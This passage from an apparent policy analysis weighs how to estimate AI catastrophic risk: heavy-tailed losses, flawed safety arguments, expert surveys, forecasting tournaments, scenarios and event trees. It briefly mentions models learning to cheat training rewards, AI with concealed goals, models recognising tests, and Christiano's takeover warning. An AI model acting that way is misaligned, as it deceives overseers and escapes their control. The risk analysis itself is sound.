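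Combining different kinds of failure in one record can also make the record look too reassuring. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) compares ways of judging driverless cars after a failure. A modest amount of trouble-free driving can be enough to restore confidence if the analysis ignores the differences between failure modes, but under a more cautious analysis that separates them, no amount may be enough to restore 95% confidence. For the same reason, a review should not count years without a cyber disaster as evidence that models are safe in biology.

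### Why past losses can understate future ones

Expected loss depends on the size of disasters as well as their frequency, and the obvious way to estimate size is to average past losses. This fails when losses have a heavy tail, a pattern in which a few extreme events account for most of the total. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = (L / x)^α

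Here L is the smallest loss in the records, and a lower α means a heavier tail. The expected loss is αL / (α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. Suppose the smallest recorded incident costs $1 million:

| α | Median loss | Expected loss | Share of expected loss from incidents over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.4 million | $2 million | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | $1.6 million | $3 million | 3% |
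| 1.1 | $1.9 million | $11 million | 50% |
| 1.05 | $1.9 million | $21 million | 71% |

With an α of 1.1, only one incident in 2,000 costs more than $1 billion, California's threshold for a catastrophe, but those incidents account for half of the expected loss. A record of 200 incidents has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The average loss in a record without them would be about $5.5 million, half the true figure, and the error could not be detected from the record itself. More data on ordinary incidents improves the estimate of α only slowly. With 20 incidents, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6, a range that covers most of the table and includes values for which the expected loss is infinite.

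Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, found a very heavy tail in the deaths from 72 epidemics since 429 BC. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people, but the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for nearly two fifths of the deaths, and without it the average falls to about 3 million. Their estimate of the tail corresponds to an α of about 0.6, low enough to make the expected number of deaths infinite.

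The true expected death toll can't be infinite, because an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore rescaled the data to account for this limit, fitted a curve to the epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, and converted the result back to the original scale. This raised the average for those large epidemics from 13.9 million deaths to 20.1 million, and the average for all epidemics from 4.9 million to 7 million.

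*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalyses the same data and finds that they may be compatible with a Pareto tail, but that the evidence for one is not conclusive. This is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure of 7 million. But the simple average is still unreliable, because it depends heavily on whether the record happens to include something like the Black Death.

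Nobody has enough data on AI losses to measure how likely extreme losses are. Cirillo and Taleb contrast epidemics, in which harm multiplies, with falls from ladders, in which it does not. An AI agent that can repeat a successful attack on thousands of targets is more like an epidemic, so it is reasonable to assume that AI losses have a heavy tail. As far as is known, the incidents at AI companies in 2026 did little damage, but their average damage would be a poor estimate of the damage to expect from future incidents.

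### When the argument itself may be wrong

With so little to learn from the record, a developer or a government may instead calculate the risk from theory and arrive at a tiny number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a number is really the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The full chance is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

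where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a million, there is a 0.1% chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the possibility of a flaw. If the report's engineers refined their calculation until it gave one in a billion, the total would fall only to about ten in a million. Checking the argument would be a better use of their time.

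A 0.1% estimate for the chance of a flaw is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Errors can enter through the theory, the model or the arithmetic. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the four to eight they had predicted, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

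AI evaluation is a much younger field than nuclear physics, and good organisations have made mistakes in it. METR corrected its curve fitting, and AISI accidentally gave models extra access in its hardest hacking test. If the chance of a flaw is 5%, the total in the example rises to about 500 in a million, or 1 in 2,000.

Ord and colleagues argue that correcting for error will nearly always raise an estimate close to zero, because even though a flaw could mean that the true risk is lower, the estimate has almost no room to fall. By the same reasoning, people who are almost certain of disaster should lower their estimates. The correction hardly matters for moderate estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny", so the argument applies mainly to reports that call the risk negligible.

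Another objection is that, by this argument, nobody could ever do anything, because nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. Many routes from AI to catastrophe are at least plausible, so this answer is not a reason to dismiss them.

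The weakest part of the calculation is the 1% risk if the argument fails. Nobody knows how to estimate it, and Ord and colleagues admit that it is the hardest term to estimate. If that figure were 0.01%, the total would be only 1.1 in a million, and the correction would barely matter. Their method is therefore more useful for showing that a very low estimate is unreliable than for producing a replacement.

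A safety conclusion is less likely to be wrong if independent arguments support it. Physicists gave two arguments that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would not create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. The first was that, in theory, such black holes evaporate. The second was that if this theory were wrong, black holes created by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that still exist. If each of two arguments has a 1% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. An AI developer can similarly argue both that a model can't carry out an attack and that its safeguards would stop it from trying. But if both claims rest on tests that the model could recognise, the same mistake could make both wrong.

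### When nobody would be left to notice

Ord and colleagues' main example of a flawed safety argument concerns the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. Physicists had argued that it was safe partly because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space without destroying the Earth or the stars. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom objected that nobody would have been left to observe the Earth's destruction, so its survival was not enough to show that such disasters are rare.

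Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended this objection to natural disasters. Imagine 1,000 planets with people on them, each with a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption that people have only a 10% chance of surviving. About 500 planets have the eruption, and people survive on 50 of them. On the other 500 nothing happens. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times as high as the survivors' records suggest. In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance that people survive it, the records understate the risk by a factor of

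(1 − P + PQ) / Q

As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in probability estimates based on history for events certain to cause extinction.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this leaves out half of the evidence, because long survival is itself a reason to think that deadly disasters are rare. In a forum discussion of the paper, Trammell gave an example in which the yearly risk of an eruption that would end humanity is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 10, and the two seem equally likely at first. The chance of surviving ten years is about 0.1% at the higher risk and 35% at the lower. People who survive that long should therefore be more than 99% sure that the lower figure is right, even though they could not have observed their own extinction.

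According to Thomas, the factor of 5.5 compares a known risk of 50% with the frequency of eruptions that survivors would expect to see, but a historian knows the frequency and wants to estimate the risk. Survivors tend to have seen fewer eruptions than the risk would predict, but their survival also makes a low risk more likely, and over a long record the two effects cancel out.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened on Earth. The Martian can plainly treat the Earth's long survival as evidence of low risk. A human historian has the same facts, so it is hard to see why the historian should reach a different conclusion.

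This reply is persuasive, but it depends partly on how people should reason about their own existence, which philosophers still dispute. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead tested how much the worry would change their limits. In their simplest model, in which the ability to study the past could arise at any time, the limits changed by less than a factor of two. In that model, if extinction were common, the few species that developed science would have done so early and so have short histories, unlike ours. The bias became severe only when they assumed that science almost never arises early, which they considered implausible.

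None of this applies to the catastrophes that California's law mainly describes. If a blackout killed 1,000 people, millions of others would be alive to record it, so Q would be 1 and the formula would give a factor of 1, meaning no bias. Even if a disaster killed 1% of humanity and each person had a 99% chance of being there to count it, the factor would be about 1.005 with P at 50%. The dispute matters only for disasters that leave few or no survivors, and for AI it makes little practical difference even for those. If Thomas is right that survival counts as ordinary evidence, three years of survival still rule out only an annual chance above 63%.

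## Expert judgement and forecasting

When a government cannot estimate the probability of catastrophe from tests and records, it can use expert elicitation, which means collecting people's judgements in a structured way and combining them. In 2022 and 2023, groups of researchers and forecasters gave median probabilities between 0.38% and 10% that AI would cause human extinction or something comparable. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement, and the rest comes from the choice of people, the wording of the question and the method of combining the answers.

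### People, wording and averages

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the best-known survey, in which 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues answered questions in autumn 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Only 15% of the people contacted took part, and they may have cared more about the subject than the rest.

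The choice of respondents can affect a survey's results more than anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard University gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to nearly the same question. People who attend an event about extinction are not typical, but AI researchers are not ideal judges either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of them knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures. A survey cannot show whether studying the risk makes people worry or worried people choose to study it.

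Wording also changes the answers. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and the combined answer was 17 years away. They asked the other half how likely this was by given years, and those answers implied that the 50% point was 34 years away. The combined date was 2047 when they asked about all tasks and 2116 when they asked about all occupations, although an occupation is mostly a collection of tasks.

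The median estimate was 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances, but 10% for the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control AI. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome and cannot be more likely than all of them combined. Each person saw only one version of the question, so the inconsistency is in the group's answers and not in any individual's. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower figures after seeing the odds of some other rare events.

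Organisers then have to combine the answers into one estimate. Suppose five experts give 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The median is 2% and the average is 12.5%. Another common method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives 2.5%. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the average is the correct probability and the one to use when calculating expected loss. But a single extreme answer can dominate the average. In the 2023 survey, the same 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%, so a politician could cite it for a risk of either 1 in 20 or about 1 in 6.

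### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on surveys by having participants debate each other. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons, and the others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them with others of their own type. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and everyone debated and forecast again.

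After months of argument, the two groups still disagreed. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that the AI specialists' median estimate of the probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The middle half of the specialists' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers offered money for persuading others.

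By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
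| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the specialists and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving faster than expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

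The specialists may also have done better on AI simply because they expected fast progress in every technology, as their answers to the climate questions suggest. Their median forecast for direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Across all the short-term questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups beat members of the public but did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the rule either.

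The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views about catastrophe. So neither the superforecasters' reputation nor the specialists' better results on AI is a good reason to prefer that group's estimate (0.38% and 3%, respectively). With only 38 questions, however, the institute could have missed a modest link.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The results of a single tournament go out of date, so the institute now regularly surveys the same people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

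Even in this careful project, the institute misreported the answers to one question. To make forecasts of distant scenarios scoreable, it asked experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to choose "rapid progress". After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

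The panel's most useful result for California is its forecast of a harm close in size to the state's threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly 16% by that year. The forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. An ordinary error of that kind would probably fall outside SB 53's definition.

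For a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the experts' answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The table compares their estimates with the earlier ones:

| Who answered | Event | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
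| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress to 2030 is slow | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% |

Experts have so far underestimated the pace of progress. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert predicted an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The experts expected eight hours by 2030, a level that models had probably reached by METR's November measurements.

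Forecasts also underestimated progress in mathematics. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave AI an even chance of solving something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million award, within about 27 years. In 2025 the LEAP experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, as Live Science reported.

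These errors also affect the risk estimates. The LEAP experts put the risk of catastrophe about five times higher if AI progress is rapid. If they have underestimated the chance of rapid progress, then by their own reasoning their overall estimate of that risk is too low, unless progress on tests carries over poorly to the real world.

### Forecasts made by AI

Reviewers may soon be able to get forecasts from AI systems instead of people. On the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the professionals' lead was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot.

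Other comparisons have produced similar results. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and AI systems, humans came first and second and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Agence France-Presse reported that AI systems took the top two places in the summer contest. In July the institute found several systems statistically level with superforecasters on its own benchmark, though *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* warns that the institute last collected human forecasts for the comparison in 2024.

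The questions in these contests are about events such as elections and company results, which are settled within months. An AI system can answer thousands of them, so it could build up a much longer record than any person. But that record would not measure how well the system forecasts catastrophes.

### How many questions it takes to judge a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of many rare events, and a critic thinks the true figure is 0.1%. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in the forecaster's favour by 0.01/0.001, or 10. Each one that does not happen multiplies them by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, which slightly favours the critic. Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying, and the average gain per question for whoever is right is

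forecaster right: 0.01 × ln(10) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.0141

critic right: 0.001 × ln(0.1) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) = 0.0067

To reach odds of 20 to 1, the total has to reach ln(20), which is about 3. That takes about 210 questions if the forecaster is right and about 450 if the critic is.

These are averages, and chance can easily produce a misleading record. Even if the forecaster is right, there is a 12% chance that none of the 210 events happens, and the record would then favour the critic by nearly 7 to 1. The questions must also be independent. Asking about the same grid attack in 50 states does not give 50 independent results if one software flaw could cause all of them. At one independent question a year about a national catastrophe, 210 questions would take until the 23rd century, long after the forecaster's methods and the technology had changed.

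Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that far more questions are needed. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Showing that the other is better would take about 100 million questions under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. It would take about a trillion under the Brier score, which penalises squared errors.

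Their numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. About 99% of the questions then add only noise. If both forecasters answered the same questions, the noise would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score, including about 1,000 on events with a true probability below 1%. Their conclusion still holds, because nobody has even 210 resolved questions about AI disasters, let alone 1,000.

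### Whether these probabilities should guide policy

The scoring problem is one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with similar past events, an accepted theory or a good forecasting record, and that none of these is available for extinction from AI. On their view, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a better justification than a guess.

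Past events are of limited use in forecasting catastrophic risk from advanced AI. A car insurer can look at thousands of similar drivers, but there is no such reference class for the arrival of machines more capable than people. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but only for present technology. Past records are more useful for the smaller disasters in California's law. Blackouts, industrial accidents and cyberattacks have all happened many times, and engineers can use those records for at least some of the steps involved.

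Their point about theory depends on a comparison with asteroids. Scientists know how often small asteroids hit the Earth and how impact energy relates to size, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any on record. No comparable law connects a model's abilities to the number of people it will kill. That could change for particular pathways to harm if analysts can estimate each step, but it has not changed for a general loss of control over AI.

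Evidence since 2024 supports what they wrote about track records, but not their advice about which group to believe. They wrote that anyone using these estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the specialists', because earlier research had found generalists more accurate. The later check of the tournament found the two groups equally accurate overall and the superforecasters less accurate on AI.

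Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe in AI's power are more likely to work in the field. This may be true, but the same people have underestimated the speed of progress. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score encourages unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range, because it very harshly penalizes saying "never" and being wrong. But the score rewards reporting the average, as they acknowledge in a note. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should report about 5%, which is the correct probability given what they believe.

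The main reply to their case is that a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone states it. On financial grounds, a safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above

break-even probability = cost / (share of the risk removed × size of the loss)

In the earlier example, a $20 million safeguard halves the yearly chance of a $10 billion blackout, so it breaks even if the chance without it is 0.4%. A government that rejects the safeguard is acting as if the chance is lower, unless it has another reason, such as fairness to the companies that would pay. Officials who refuse to discuss the number have still relied on one, and nobody can check it. Hickman (2024), who works at Metaculus, similarly argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stated probabilities let people see later who was accurate.

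A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed that they do this themselves. They advise governments not to restrict AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to see how they can be confident about whether a policy would raise or lower it.

Even if the reply is right, officials still have to judge whether the probability of disaster is above or below the break-even point, which is easier than finding an exact probability but can still be too hard. A cheap safeguard may have a break-even point so low that nearly everyone agrees the safeguard is worth buying. But if a pause in AI development costs $50 billion and halves the chance of a $5 trillion disaster, the break-even point is 2%, and experts' estimates fall on both sides of it. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice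 to choose policies that help across a range of estimates is sensible for the cheap safeguard, but it does not settle whether to pause, because pausing and doing nothing are each bad policies for part of the range.

### Christiano's warning

Reviewers must also deal with strong claims from individual experts. In November 2026 Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He helped invent a widely used method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, later led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. One of his reasons, reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), is that training rewards models for scoring well, which is not the same as helping people, and that models are learning to cheat.

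A reviewer should first check what an estimate covers. Wells (2026) records in *Driverless* that Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with their own goals "call the shots" and people can no longer stop them. Christiano thought it reasonably likely, but not certain, that many people would die. A takeover might therefore kill fewer than 50 people and not meet the death threshold in California's law, so his figure cannot be compared directly with estimates of extinction.

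His estimates also depend on different conditions. On a podcast a week later, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers race ahead without precautions (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports a figure near 50% over three years if AI companies fail to act. A constant risk of 10% a year would add up to 27% over three years, and reaching 50% would take about 21% a year. The estimates can be consistent because the 50% figure assumes that companies fail to act, but a headline that omitted this condition would make the three-year risk look nearly twice the 27% implied by 10% a year.

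Splitting the estimate into parts makes it easier to examine. Christiano also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if development does not slow. If a takeover requires superintelligence, a 10% risk implies roughly a 30% chance of takeover once it exists. Someone who disagrees can then say whether they doubt the speed of development or the danger of superintelligence, and METR's measurements provide evidence about the speed.

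The outcome after a year would be only weak evidence about Christiano's estimate of a roughly 10% chance of AI takeover. Compared with a sceptic who gives 1%, a year without a takeover would count against him by a factor of only 1.1. A year without superintelligence would count against him by a factor of about 1.5, provided that companies had not slowed down. His standing does not make the 10% a measurement, since equally qualified people give much lower figures. He was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he admitted few people share his view that companies should pause.

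Some of Christiano's reasons are much easier to check than his probability. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the internal systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms. If thieves can take a company's methods, a rival could use them to carry on while that company slows down for safety. He thought fixing this would take months, possibly a year. A government could hire people to try to break in, then require better security based on the results alone, whether it thought the chance of a takeover was 10% or 0.1%.

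## Scenarios and risk models

Experts can describe how a disaster might happen even when they disagree about how likely it is. Scenario analysis turns such descriptions into several possible futures, usually without probabilities, so that officials can test their plans against each. Probabilistic risk assessment breaks an accident into steps, estimates the chance of each and combines them into one figure. Engineers have applied it to nuclear reactors for half a century, long enough to learn which of its results are reliable.

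### Three sets of scenarios

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios. They reviewed research, interviewed nine experts and extrapolated trends in 50% time horizons. The figures below are for software engineering.

| Scenario | Assumption | Task length in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
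|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Task length doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | The doubling time stays the same | 24 days | Power of computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | Cost of DNA sequencing |

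Hobbs and colleagues give reasons to believe and to doubt each scenario. Continued progress is plausible because developers could train models with 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 before electricity supplies start to limit them around 2030. Progress might stall if training models to reason brings few gains outside mathematics and programming, though some new methods would probably still appear. It might accelerate if AI helps to build better AI, but the evidence for this was mixed. One randomised trial found that AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%, while two others found gains of 26% and 30%.

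Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to rule out any of the four scenarios, and they assigned no probabilities. However, most of what the experts they interviewed expected for 2030 matched slower or continued progress. Readers could easily miss this because the four scenarios are described at equal length.

The lowest scenario was out of date before it was published. The analysis came out in February 2026 but used information only up to October 2025, and by February Claude Opus 4.5 already had a time horizon of about five hours. METR's November 2026 figure of a work week exceeds the two days given for slower progress if a day means eight working hours, and is close to it if a day means 24 hours. Progress could still stall, but at a much higher level than the lowest scenario describes.

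The British government's scenarios cover more than the pace of progress. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set that officials developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The officials picked five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and the experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. The new edition adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty and scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5.

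The most useful scenarios to compare for catastrophic risk are Slow Burn and Open Frontier. Progress slows in both, and both score 1 for capability. But in Slow Burn, which scores 4 for security, defenders generally keep pace with attackers. Open Frontier scores 2 for security. In that scenario, models that anyone can download come close to the best private ones, and attackers generally get ahead. Equally capable AI can therefore be much more dangerous in one world than in another, and a chart of time horizons would not show the difference.

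Scenarios are good for testing how a plan holds up under differences like this. Suppose a government plans to rely on AI companies to suspend abusive users. The plan has some chance of working in the Transformation Economy scenario, where two American companies dominate and downloadable models lag by about 18 months. It fails in Open Frontier, because attackers can run a capable model on their own computers. Officials can then add a measure that helps in both scenarios, such as repairing software flaws faster.

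Scenario exercises are less useful for producing findings. The Government Office for Science lists as its first key finding that "AI capabilities will continue to increase". But even the lowest capability score in its scheme represents systems substantially better than today's, so every scenario had to include an increase.

Canadian officials deliberately looked at more extreme possibilities. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. The organisers combined five speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers to produce 30 scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain in *AI National Security Scenarios* that they kept five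 and favoured extreme ones because these are harder to deal with and governments usually neglect them.

### Why a vivid scenario can mislead

The number of scenarios that contain an event reflects what the organisers wanted to discuss, not how likely the event is. Three of the five Canadian scenarios involve superintelligence, which does not imply a 60% chance of it. In two of those three, people can control the superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think such control is highly unlikely, but they included it because some companies and policymakers are hoping for it.

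Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely, though often easier to believe. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people that year. They asked others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that deadly. The second group gave higher estimates, although any such flood would also count as a flood in North America.

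The British Take-Off scenario has many such details, including AI systems with concealed goals, a public-private partnership that controls the best American models, a nationalised Chinese AI industry and unemployment above recession levels. If a scenario has six features and each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a 1 in 64 chance, but a minister who has just read three pages about it may well think it more likely.

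Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AI matching or far exceeding human abilities within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to be unprepared. This is convincing for planning, which costs little, but a measure that costs billions needs a better-supported probability than the scenarios provide.

### Building an event tree

An event tree is one way to calculate such a probability. It starts with an event that could set off an accident and follows what might happen next, with a branch wherever a safeguard may hold or fail. The example below is an attack on a town's water system by people using AI. Its probabilities are invented, and each applies only if the attackers have got through the earlier steps.

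| Step | Chance that it goes the attackers' way | Share of attacks that end here |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers get into the utility's office network | 20% | 80% |
| They reach the system that controls water treatment | 10% | 18% |
| They make a dangerous change that automatic safeguards do not block | 10% | 1.8% |
| Staff fail to notice before the water reaches homes | 5% | 0.19% |

The remaining 0.01% of attacks harm the public:

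chance of harm per attack = 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. If attackers make five serious attempts a year, the yearly chance is about 1 in 2,000.

The analyst finds the marginal risk by repeating the calculation without AI. Suppose there would be half as many attacks, and attackers would be half as likely to succeed at each of the first two steps. The yearly chance would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times lower, or 1 in 16,000, so AI would account for seven eighths of the risk.

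A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. Staff might fail to notice the change because the sensors and the routine water samples both miss it, or because nobody with the authority to cut off the supply responds in time. When two things must both go wrong, the analyst multiplies their chances. When either is enough, the analyst works out the chance that neither goes wrong and subtracts it from 1. If the sensors and the samples each miss the change 20% of the time, and the response fails 1% of the time, then

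chance that staff fail = 1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) × (1 − 0.01) = 0.0496

which gives the 5% in the table.

### How errors affect the total

Nobody would know these probabilities exactly. Suppose each of the four in the event tree could be about three times lower or higher than the figure given, a tenfold range. The chance of harm per attack could then be anywhere from 1 in a million, if all four are at the bottom of their ranges, to 1 in 100, if all four are at the top. The highest estimate is 10^4 = 10,000 times the lowest.

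Such extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, because some estimates will probably be too high and others too low. Analysts account for this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each step from its range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the draws follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results fall between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, a factor of 100 instead of 10,000. The average result is about 2.6 times the central figure, because high draws raise it more than low draws reduce it.

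But the errors may not be independent. An analyst who underestimates the attackers' skill will probably set several of the probabilities too low, and the true uncertainty then moves back towards a factor of 10,000. Running the simulation more times would not reveal this mistake.

The steps themselves can also share a cause. Suppose one utility in ten is badly neglected, and attackers are five times as likely to succeed at every step there as at a well-run one. The averages across all utilities can still be exactly 20%, 10%, 10% and 5%. But if attackers choose their targets at random, multiplying those averages understates the chance of harm by a factor of

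(0.9 + 0.1 × 5^4) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 5)^4 = 63.4 / 3.84 = 16.5

The true chance per attack is about 1 in 600, and nearly all of it comes from the neglected utilities. If attackers look for weak targets, the chance is higher.

### What nuclear engineers learned

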